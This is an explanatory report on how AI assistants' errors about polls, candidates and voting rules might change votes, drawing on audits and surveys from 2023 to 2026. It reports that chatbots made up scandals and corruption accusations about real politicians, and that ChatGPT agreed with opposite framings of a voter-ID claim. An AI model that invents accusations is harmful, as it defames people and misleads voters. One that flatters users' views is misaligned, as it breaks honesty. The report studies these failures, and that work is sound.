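# Could AI errors about polls and candidates change how people vote?

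## What has to happen before an AI error changes a vote?

An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. Search engines also offer AI summaries, which are machine-written answers that appear above the usual list of links. Voters use both to find out when the vote is, who is standing, who is ahead and what the candidates have done, and some of the answers are wrong.

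Most of these questions are requests for facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on logs from the chatbots Grok and ChatGPT. Political questions made up between 5 and 18% of the total, and users wanted facts much more often than advice on whom to vote for. Some do want advice, such as Mia Taylor, who photographed a Los Angeles County ballot and asked Anthropic's assistant Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Claude at first declined. A false answer to a factual question differs from an attempt to persuade because nobody intends it and it can favour any side or none.

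### How an assistant produces an election answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text. Its training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model contains nothing about later events. France called a snap election in the summer of 2024. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that the company's model could not give the new timing because its training data ran only through April.

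Web search fills this gap when it runs. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that whether ChatGPT searches can depend on the question, though users can also select search themselves. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models, given more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections, searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. The remaining 8% and 5% of answers relied on training data alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries. The model then writes a summary from the pages the search returns.

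Most chatbot errors about news seem to arise when the chatbot searches for sources, and few when it summarizes them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories and sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing adequate. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details, which the chatbot repeated faithfully. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. These shares are approximate because three language models sorted the answers by majority vote and disagreed completely on 9% of cases. With search switched off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The questions covered general news, but a search about an election could also return a page on the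 right topic with the wrong details, such as last month's poll or a candidate list from before the filing deadline.

A voter's question can also introduce the error. When Suzgun and colleagues planted small falsehoods in some questions, four chatbots' scores fell from between 88 and 96% to between 19 and 70%. For example, a voter who asks why a candidate withdrew may be given a reason even though the candidate is still running.

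An outdated candidate list shows how these steps combine. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the US nonprofit States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries who was running for governor of Arizona. At least nine people had declared and filing was still open, but every written answer left someone out. For questions about candidates, the assistants relied most on Wikipedia and hardly ever linked to the state's election site, where filings appear first. So when a new candidate files, the summary can draw on a web page that doesn't yet include them and present the older list as complete. Every name on that list is correct, but a voter who would have liked the new candidate never hears of them.

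The companies now bypass open web search for some facts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a direct feed of voting rules from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles them with election officials, and another of vote counts from The Associated Press. Richardson writes in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google has put similar official data into its AI summaries and Gemini. OpenAI's announcement mentions no such feed for opinion polls or candidate lists, so the answers most likely to affect whom someone votes for still depend on what a search finds. Those results can be poor. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 AI-written guides, Schaul and Duncan (2026) often traced the errors to websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated.

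### Four types of error

The mistakes that could matter to a voter fall into four types:

- Wrong poll figure. The answer misstates a candidate's or party's support, names the wrong leader, or presents an old poll as the current one.
- Wrong or missing candidate. Schaul and Duncan received a ChatGPT guide for a Missouri address with a US Senate race that did not exist, and a Claude guide for Wyoming that listed local politicians as running for federal office.
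- False claim about a candidate's conduct or positions. In tests by the British think tank Demos, chatbots made up an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The problem is not new: AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) found invented controversies in Bing Chat's answers about the Bavarian, Hessian and Swiss elections of that year.
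- Wrong voting date or rule. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, report that Meta's chatbot twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026. Americans voted on November 3.

Any of these can be a factual error, which someone can check and find false, or an omission, where everything in the answer is true but something the voter needs is missing. De la Fuente and colleagues graded the two separately, marking an answer "incomplete" when its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected over a missed step. The distinction greatly affects how bad the assistants look. In its second round of tests, States United found no factual errors, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete.

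### From a question to a result

For AI errors to change the outcome of an election, voters must ask an AI a question, get a wrong answer and believe it. That belief must then change whom they vote for or whether they vote. The changes must not cancel out across all voters, and the race must be close enough for the net change to decide it.

A hypothetical voter, Dana, lives in a city where whoever gets the most votes becomes mayor. Dana likes Ruiz best, would accept Cole and wants above all to keep Hart out. The latest poll has Ruiz on 36%, Hart on 35% and Cole on 29%. A week before the vote, Dana asks an AI assistant who is ahead. The assistant finds a poll from two months earlier, with Ruiz on 18% and the other two nearly level, and presents it as current.

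Many voters never get a wrong answer from AI about an election because they do not ask. In surveys of Americans in 2026, the share who had used AI for election information ranged from 8% (Pew Research Center, cited by Bode and Groome) to two in five (cited by Schaul and Duncan). Those who do ask may ask about something other than polls or candidates, or may get a correct answer.

Dana might also not believe it, because the link under the answer shows a date and the newer poll may have been on the local news. The closest experimental evidence is mildly reassuring. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,858 people research political issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups' knowledge improved by almost the same amount. However, the trials didn't measure whether people believed poll figures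 or how they voted.

Suppose Dana does believe the false figure. Dana now thinks Ruiz can't win, so Dana votes for Cole to stop Hart. A voter who believed the same figure but cared less about stopping Hart would have stayed with Ruiz.

One voter switching from Ruiz to Cole matters little if another wrong answer moves someone from Cole to Ruiz. The effect on the result depends on the net direction of the errors, meaning how far they favour one side after subtracting those that favour the other: 0 if they cancel and 1 if they all favour the same side. Independent errors would tend to cancel, but assistants' errors are often not independent. AlgorithmWatch collected almost 600,000 chatbot answers about three German state elections in 2024 and found that the same problems often recurred. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong details, mostly on Hindi questions, in answers from four different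 companies' chatbots. A shared error, which many voters receive because they use the same system or source, pushes votes in one direction within a single race. It may not do so across a country, because the old poll that hurts Ruiz here may help a candidate of the same party in the next city.

Suppose 2,000 people made the same switch as Dana and nobody made the opposite one. If Ruiz would otherwise have beaten Hart by 10,000 votes, Ruiz still wins. If the lead would have been 1,500, Hart becomes mayor, which is what Dana switched to prevent.

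An error about the date or the rules needs fewer steps to change a vote, because it doesn't have to change Dana's opinion of the candidates. If Dana wrongly believes that the election is on Wednesday and arrives that day, the vote is lost whatever Dana thinks of Hart. Such losses can still cancel out if each candidate's supporters lose the same number of votes.

### How a poll figure can move a voter

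Dana voted strategically, which means voting for someone other than one's favourite because the favourite seems unable to win. Strategic voting requires at least three options and some belief about their chances, which often comes from polls.

Polls can also influence voters who make no such calculation. In the bandwagon effect, a candidate or party gains support because people learn that it is popular or rising. In the underdog effect, it gains support because people learn that it is behind. Since a reported lead can therefore attract some voters and push others toward the opponent, an answer that overstates a candidate's support does not necessarily help that candidate.

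Small errors matter more in the many countries with proportional representation that have an electoral threshold, which is the share of votes a party needs to win any seats, often 5%. If an assistant puts a party at 4% when the polls have it at 6%, the error is of ordinary size, but it implies to supporters that a vote for the party would be wasted.

### Points, per cent and ratings

A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. If a candidate's support rises from 40% to 42%, it has gone up by two points, or by 5%, because two is 5% of forty. Researchers also confuse the two. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish. They describe this in their summary as a decline of "16 percent", but it is 16 points, or about 23%. In studies of voting, the confusion usually makes the effect look larger. A candidate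 who goes from 20 supporters in a hundred to 25 has gained five points of the vote, which can be reported in a headline as 25%.

Many experiments ask people to rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moves, but that change doesn't show how many people would vote differently. Suppose a hundred voters all favour Ruiz, and all rate Ruiz four points lower after reading a false claim. Those who had rated Ruiz thirty points above the next candidate still vote for Ruiz. Only those whose preference was narrower than four points switch. There may be three such voters, which would lower Ruiz's share of the vote by three percentage points, or there may be none. The average rating falls by four points either way, so converting it into votes requires knowing how many people were nearly undecided before they read the claim.

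### Why nobody has measured the effect directly

Researchers could compare the votes of people who received a wrong answer with those of similar people who received a right one, but the ballot is secret, so they would have to rely on what people say they did. People who consult assistants may also differ from people who do not in age, interest and certainty, which would make a simple comparison unreliable. Assigning false voting dates at random before a real election would solve that problem, but an ethics board would be very unlikely to allow it.

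AI answers are recorded less well than votes. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that the same question can get a different answer from one week to the next, that Google's AI summaries vanish when the user closes the page, and that the companies hold any lasting record. If no researcher asked an assistant a particular question last October, nobody can now establish what it would have answered. States United ran into this problem during its own tests. Around February 2, 2026, Google began replacing its written election summaries, which had averaged about 225 words, with a list of links. The summaries then returned on some days.

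Answers also differ between people. Many assistants store notes about their users, and *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how such notes affect answers to questions about the midterms. Across 3,000 trials with six models, Hagar held the search results fixed and varied only the note. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. Hagar did not measure whether the answers themselves were false. Still, audits, in which researchers put set questions to assistants and grade the replies, often use blank accounts, so they may not show what Dana saw.

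Researchers have therefore measured the links one at a time, with different people, in different countries and years. Audits measure how often answers are wrong, surveys measure how many people ask and how much they trust what they read, and experiments measure how stated votes change when people see a poll, a false claim or biased search results. Any figure for the whole chain comes from multiplying these estimates together, so one weak estimate makes the result less reliable even if the others are good.

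## How often do AI assistants get polls and candidates wrong?

Published failure rates for AI answers about elections range from 0 to 90%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures. In three audits from 2026, about a third of the answers contained at least one factual error. Answers about voting rules were more accurate, with errors in at most 12% of English replies. Lists of candidates often left people out. Evidence on poll figures is the most limited, because the only graded answers to poll questions come from a 2023 test of a chatbot that Microsoft has since renamed.

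### Bing Chat in 2023

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes a test of Bing Chat, a search chatbot that Microsoft built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and now calls Copilot. From 21 August to 2 October 2023, automated browsers asked it about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse and the national election in Switzerland, and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people graded 1,374 of the answers and found that 420 (31%) contained a factual error, 538 (39%) evaded the question and 416 (30%) were accurate. The standard for accuracy was strict, because a correct answer counted as an evasion if it warned that the information might change. German answers contained errors more often than English ones (37% versus 20%).

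The researchers asked 12 times what the latest polls showed for Bavaria and got three correct answers. The other nine made some parties look weaker than they were, or gave parties a better chance of entering the state parliament than the polls did. One answer, from 8 September, gave averages of the last three polls. It put the Freie Wähler (Free Voters), a party in the state government, at 6.7% and said the party had clearly lost support after a scandal. The party had actually risen in the polls after the scandal, which arose from allegations that its leader, Hubert Aiwanger, had distributed an antisemitic leaflet at school.

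Four days later, another answer put the Freie Wähler at 4%. Forecasts that day gave the party 12% to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*. Bavaria has a 5% electoral threshold, so anyone who believed the answer would have expected a governing party to lose all its seats.

Wrong answers often linked to correct sources. Some answers gave different figures from the cited page, or listed the parties in a different order. Of the 26 poll answers that cited dawum.de, a site that collects German polls, about four in five contained an error. Assistants now seem much better at copying from a page, judging by the 2026 test with BBC stories.

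Bing Chat was no more accurate about candidates. The researchers asked 13 times for the parties' lead candidates in Hesse and got three correct answers. Many answers named Volker Bouffier for the conservative CDU, more than a year after he had retired from politics. The answers also changed between dates. A list of Hessian candidates contained two outdated names on 21 August, was correct on 24 August, and contained different outdated names a week later.

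Microsoft told the researchers that it had corrected some of the answers. When they repeated several questions in November, two answers gave the correct Bavarian poll figures, though the election was over by then. Two out of three questions about corruption allegations still produced invented stories. One of these stories cited AlgorithmWatch's own website as a source.

Other chatbots of the time were also unreliable. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models to 26 questions that US voters might ask. According to Proof News, which published the results, they rated as inaccurate nearly half of the answers from Anthropic's Claude and more than 60% of those from Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. GPT-4 did best. The rates are rough because each model gave only 26 answers,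 and the companies replaced all five models long ago.

### The audits of 2025 and 2026

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025, it asked them about registration, polling places, dates, mail voting, candidates and vote counting in six US states. It collected 497 answers and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it collected another 402 answers from three states and found no errors.

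Some of this improvement may come from the study's design. The second round dropped three states, and at least 79 of its answers were only lists of links, which leave little room for factual errors, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions. The links don't explain why ChatGPT's errors disappeared too, so the progress is probably real. Some errors may remain, since even 300 independent answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 1%.

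In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary ones about how to vote, and seven analysts graded the replies against answers the team had prepared from official sources. In English, 6% were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete. The researchers concluded that the inaccurate and outdated answers, 12% in all, could seriously mislead a voter. GPT-5.5 answered accurately and completely 89% of the time and Muse Spark 61%, with the others in between.

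The other five for each state were loaded questions about disputed claims, such as voting by noncitizens. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones.

The British think tank Demos tested five services on the Scottish parliamentary election of May 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI summaries, Grok and Replika, a chatbot that people mostly use for companionship. *The New Election Threat* says that on 27 March Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies. Local Government Lawyer reports that 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors, including a wrong election date and wrong advice about whether voters need identification.

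Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, ran a much larger audit. Its *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 questions about politics, the economy, health and other news. The company graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

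The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether chatbots would agree with conspiracy theories about US elections. Its researchers posed as people who sympathised with the theories and kept pushing when a chatbot disagreed. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, discussed the results with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but one answer in three contained a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or a misleading citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages, some of which the US administration had taken down.

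### Why the rates run from 0 to 90%

The table shows the share of answers in each recent audit that contained a factual error and the share that failed on a wider definition, where both figures exist.

| Audit | Tested or published | Subject | Factual error | Wider definition of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, round one | Sept–Oct 2025 | US voting rules and candidates | 7–8% | – |
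| States United, round two | Jan–Feb 2026 | US voting rules and candidates | 0% | 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists for governor incomplete |
| Demos | March 2026 | Scottish election | 34.1% | 44.4% not entirely accurate |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | US election news | 36% | 90% with an error, slant or poor source |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (English) | June 2026 | US voting rules | 12%, including outdated answers | 29%, including incomplete answers |
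| Brennan Center | August 2026 | US conspiracy theories | about 33% | 50% with an error or bad citation |

The same answers can produce different error rates, depending on what counts as wrong. In the Demos test, 55.6% of answers were entirely accurate, 25.3% were partly wrong and 8.75% were entirely wrong, which puts the share with errors at 34.1%. About a tenth were neither accurate nor wrong, presumably because the assistant gave no real answer. The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes 44.4% of the answers as at least partially wrong, a figure that includes this tenth.

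Forum AI's 90% figure combines faults that matter very differently to a voter. An answer could fail because it contained a false detail, took a side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. A correct answer with a link to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, could therefore fail even though its reader learned nothing false.

Counting every error also penalises long answers, which have more chances to contain a mistake. For estimating lost or changed votes, it would be more useful to know how often assistants answer the voter's actual question wrongly, but the audits rarely report this. The 8.75% of answers that Demos graded entirely wrong, and the 12% of answers about voting rules that were inaccurate or outdated, suggest that the rate is closer to one in ten than to one in three.

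The choice of questions also affects the rates. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their rates are probably higher than a national average. The wording of the questions mattered too. Utah asks mail voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature check.

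The audits differ even on which assistant is most accurate. In the Demos test, ChatGPT was wrong 46.2% of the time and Grok only 8.97%. Forum AI found nearly the reverse across all its topics, with errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. GPT-5.5 also did far better than Grok 4.3 on voting rules. Chance or a somewhat unreliable AI judge can't easily explain differences this large. The audits covered different questions, countries and versions of the assistants, so an assistant's score in one election is a poor guide to its score in another.

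Companies object that researchers often test something other than what the public uses. When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested chatbots on misinformation, mostly unrelated to elections, OpenAI replied that access through an API, as programmers use, is not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI's objection also applies to de la Fuente and colleagues, who reached five of their six models through an API. They acknowledge that the consumer apps may have extra election safeguards, and that the June tests may not capture the full benefit of the official voting data that OpenAI and Anthropic now receive from Democracy Works.

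The June tests and the States United tests both used models or versions that are free to the public, so people who pay for stronger models may see fewer errors.

Finally, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer than any model in these audits. Better models should make fewer mistakes when the right page is easy to find, but they may help less when it isn't. In Arizona, no model in the June tests gave accurate and complete answers to more than 70% of the questions, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. The researchers suspect that up-to-date information about the state's rules was hard to find. In Ohio, the models ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the quality of the model mattered more there.

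### Missing candidates and invented scandals

The most common error in recent AI answers about candidates is leaving someone out. In States United's second round, ChatGPT omitted at least one candidate from most of its lists for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state, the official who runs elections in many states. Google's AI summaries were incomplete in 44.4% of answers about governor and 42.9% for each of the other two offices.

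The lists were worse for races with longer and less settled fields of candidates. Every answer about Arizona's race for governor was incomplete, compared with 77.8% for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania. These samples are small. The percentages are consistent with nine answers per state, or 27 in total, which would mean ChatGPT left someone out of 16 of its 18 lists. This is enough to show that omissions were common in these races, but not to estimate how common they are in others. Leaving out a candidate also matters less when that candidate has almost no support.

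False names seem rarer, although Demos found a candidate who did not exist, and one of the voter guides that Schaul and Duncan reviewed included the invented Senate race. Errors may be more common for local contests than for national ones. Finn, Bell and colleagues found that generative AI tends to shift its answers about US elections towards the national level and can make up answers to questions that need nuance.

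Assistants invent scandals much more often when the question assumes one. The two invented scandals that Demos reported came from about 375 answers. But when the researchers asked Bing Chat to explain why there were corruption allegations against a particular politician, it made up a controversy more than half the time. One answer falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a pharmaceutical lobby, and invented a denial by the politician and an official investigation.

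Newer models are better at resisting false premises, at least when journalists have already debunked them. They do less well on claims with little coverage. In the June 2026 tests, only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. A rumour about a city council candidate probably has even less coverage. Neither the Brennan Center's conspiracy theories nor the June questions about election controversies were designed to test such rumours.

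Some mistakes about candidates come from confusing two real people. Forum AI reports that Claude, in an answer about Democrats' presence on social media, attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

### Recent tests hardly cover poll figures

Nobody has published grades for current assistants comparable to the Bavarian result, in which three of 12 answers were correct. States United and de la Fuente and colleagues mainly asked assistants how to vote, though States United also asked who was running. Forum AI found errors in about one in three answers on topics relevant to voters, but that figure combines public opinion with election procedures, Iran, the economy and AI. These results don't show how often an assistant names the wrong leader or presents an old poll as new.

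People ask AI assistants for voting advice that depends on how much support candidates have. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who showed Claude a ballot, wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt, from reaching the second round. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. Whether that was good strategy depended on how much support each of the three had. Bass and Raman advanced, and Pratt did not.

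The closest recent evidence comes from finance, where figures also change from day to day. Forum AI found errors in 43% of Claude's answers and 37% of Grok's on questions about finance and markets. Typical mistakes were a share price off by a few dollars or a date off by one day. If poll answers fail in the same way, many will be slightly wrong or slightly out of date, and few will be as far off as the 4% figure for the Freie Wähler.

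Assistants today could do better or worse than Bing Chat did. They copy figures more faithfully, and a well-known national race has plenty of recent polls to find. But a mayoral race may have only two polls in a year, and an assistant could easily find the older one.

### Do the errors favour one side?

Forum AI found political slant in almost a quarter of all answers. On election questions, every slanted answer from Claude leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. The main results of these audits do not show how many factual errors helped each party.

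This is weak evidence about factual errors. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that describes voter ID laws in one party's terms to misreport polls in that party's favour. Some of the slant also reflects the view in the user's question. When the company asked ChatGPT about the claim that voter ID laws protect democracy, and then about the claim that they threaten it, the chatbot agreed both times. Answers that confirm what users already think probably change few votes.

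The causes of factual errors suggest a different kind of lean, towards established candidates. Old polls understate support for anyone who has risen since, and both of the Bavarian answers from September 2023 understated the same rising party. Old candidate lists leave out people who entered late. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics add that a chatbot is more likely to mention famous politicians, which puts lesser-known ones at a disadvantage. Such errors could therefore mostly favour the same candidates within a race, but they would put one party at a disadvantage across a country only if that party had more newcomers or was rising everywhere.

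Invented scandals vary more. When the researchers repeated a question, Bing Chat never invented the same story twice. But each story damages the person the user asked about, so if many voters ask why one candidate is corrupt and few ask about the other, the errors will still mostly hurt the first candidate.

Checking several assistants offers limited protection because they can make the same mistake. In the June 2026 tests, every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature. All six models gave an outdated answer about undated mail ballots in Pennsylvania in at least one of the two languages.

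Errors can also favour a side because of who receives them. The Spanish answers in those tests were complete less often than the English ones and wrong more often, with 18% inaccurate or outdated, compared with 12%. In Minnesota the accurate and complete share fell from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish. If people who ask in Spanish prefer one party by a wide margin, that party would lose more votes than its opponent to mistakes about the rules, even though the answers mention neither party.

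Any lean may also change during a campaign. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day until the US presidential vote and collected more than 16 million answers. Fortune (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over those months, so a lean found by an audit in the spring may be gone by November.

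## How many voters ask AI assistants, and do they believe the answers?

About one in twelve US adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. In the UK, one in five adults used a chatbot or AI search for the May 2026 elections. Many more people read AI summaries in web searches on all kinds of subjects. Most users say they trust what they read, while the wider public is much more sceptical. Nobody has measured how often voters believe a wrong answer about a poll or a candidate.

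### How many people ask

In the four days after the UK general election of July 2024, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed eligible voters about their use of chatbots. They found that 13% had asked one about politics in the previous four weeks (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). These people ticked "UK current affairs or political issues (including information about the UK general election)", so someone who had asked only about the war in Ukraine would count. When the researchers asked the same people which sources they had used to follow politics, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television. Some people apparently put a political question to a chatbot without thinking of it as a source.

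The 20% figure for May 2026 comes from a poll by the research company Opinium for Demos. The poll's dates, given in Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*, cover the week before the vote. The rise from 13% is hard to interpret because the 20% includes people who used AI search as well as chatbots, according to Local Government Lawyer.

In *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen repeated the 2024 question about sources, and 20.3% of respondents chose chatbots, more than twice the earlier 9%. However, 93.1% of respondents had used a chatbot at some time, so the sample probably contains a larger share of AI users than the country does. In Scotland, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues found in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election.

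American figures vary even more. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of adults never use chatbots for political information, so up to 44% do. A month later, a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, found that only 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. In the same month, 15% of registered voters in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* planned to seek political information from chatbots. The survey closest to the midterms, by the Pew Research Center, found that 8% said they were asking chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

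| Survey | Date | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024 | 2,499 eligible UK voters | Asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the last four weeks | 13% |
| Opinium for Demos | 30 April–6 May 2026 | 2,005 UK adults | Used a chatbot or AI search for information about the May elections | 20% |
| Yousefi and colleagues | 2026 | 2,137 UK adults | Use chatbots to find political information | 20.3% |
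| Luxton and colleagues | Week before the May 2026 vote | People in Scotland aged 16 and over | Ever used a chatbot for the Scottish election | up to 29% |
| Verasight | April 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | up to 44% |
| Rainey Center, in Anchor Change | May 2026 | US voters | Ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
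| Caucus AI | 5–10 May 2026 | 1,892 registered US voters | Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Van Green | 12–18 October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | Use chatbots for information about the midterms | 8% |

Much of the variation comes from the wording. "Politics" covers far more than one election, and people can say they plan to ask a chatbot without ever doing so. The gap between 44% and 9% is harder to explain, because both questions concerned politics in general and neither set a time limit. Perhaps people who occasionally ask a chatbot about politics will not answer "never", but also do not think of AI as something that helped them as a voter.

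Pew's 8% is the best figure for estimating the effect on an American election, since it concerns one election and comes from a panel of randomly selected adults. It may be somewhat low because the interviews ended 16 days before the vote, and some people look up their ballot only in the last few days.

Younger people use chatbots for election information more often. In Pew's survey, 11% of adults under 50 did so, compared with 4% of older adults. In Scotland, 25% of people aged 25 to 34 used them often or very often for the election, while nearly 90% of those over 65 never did. If an error lost every party the same proportion of its chatbot users' votes, it would therefore do most harm to parties with young supporters. Chatbot use seems to differ less between parties than between age groups. Yousefi and colleagues found that between 21% and 24% of Reform UK, Labour, Conservative and Liberal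 Democrat supporters got political information from chatbots, compared with 14% of Green supporters.

### The larger audience for AI summaries

In February 2026, 60% of US adults told Pew that they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). By August, 59% said they saw such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

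People who read AI summaries in search results are a separate audience from those who ask AI assistants, because they searched the web as usual and did not have to choose an assistant. Pew asked whether people *ever* read AI summaries, on any subject, so the 60% does not measure election use and would include someone who once read a summary about a recipe.

Anchor Change cites a Caucus AI poll in which 62% of voters planned to use Google to learn about candidates. If 60% of those voters read AI summaries, about 37% of all voters could see one while looking up a candidate. This is a rough upper limit, and the real share is probably lower because States United's tests found that Google does not show a written summary for every election search. In the UK, 24.6% of Yousefi and colleagues' respondents said they got political information from Google's summaries. That figure could be too low, since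 some people who read a summary will remember only that they looked something up on Google.

### What voters ask for

Voters mostly ask about candidates and about claims they have heard or read elsewhere. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on a local news site, reports what the 427 people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for the midterms wanted to know. Candidates' positions interested 76%, while 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted information about candidates' lives and careers. Another 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share wanted information about registration, polling places or postal voting. These percentages have a margin of error of nearly six points. Among all US adults, about 6% used chatbots for candidates' positions, about 3% for voting advice and about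 3% for voting rules.

British users have similar interests. In Yousefi and colleagues' survey, the most common political uses were fact-checking (35.8%), mostly of claims from social media, and reading about a particular issue (33.5%). Fewer had looked for information about a politician (17.1%), and 4.5% had used AI to help decide how to vote. In Scotland, 7% had done so for the May election. Among people in the Rainey Center poll who had used AI for politics or might do so, 44% wanted summaries of political news and 43% wanted fact-checks, the two most common answers.

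Voters also use chatbots when other information is scarce. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) used them for minor races with little news coverage, and to make tables comparing candidates for governor. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. He started with a list of every race, so an error there would have affected everything that followed.

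None of the published breakdowns has a category for opinion polls, so the share of people who get poll figures from an assistant is unknown. Someone who asks who is ahead might tick "fact-checking", "how to choose" or nothing at all. In the US, the share is unlikely to be much above the 8% who used a chatbot for the election, plus those who read a poll figure in an AI summary.

### Users trust the answers more than the public does

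In September 2024, about two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that AI tools give reliable, factual information (Swenson and Sanders, 2024, *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results*). Only 8% thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts. In Britain in 2026, almost half of the people in the Demos poll did not trust AI tools for election information (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). In Scotland, 13% considered AI's political information completely or very accurate.

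People who use the tools are more positive about them. Among those who had asked a chatbot about politics before the 2024 UK election, 87% found the replies accurate. In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of voters who used AI for political information trusted it.

The gap is partly due to wording, since the British users could also call a reply "fairly accurate", which the Scottish 13% leaves out. People who distrust chatbots also tend not to ask them about politics, and users are judging answers they have seen, most of which were probably right. Low trust among the public therefore gives little protection against errors, because the people who receive them mostly trust the tools.

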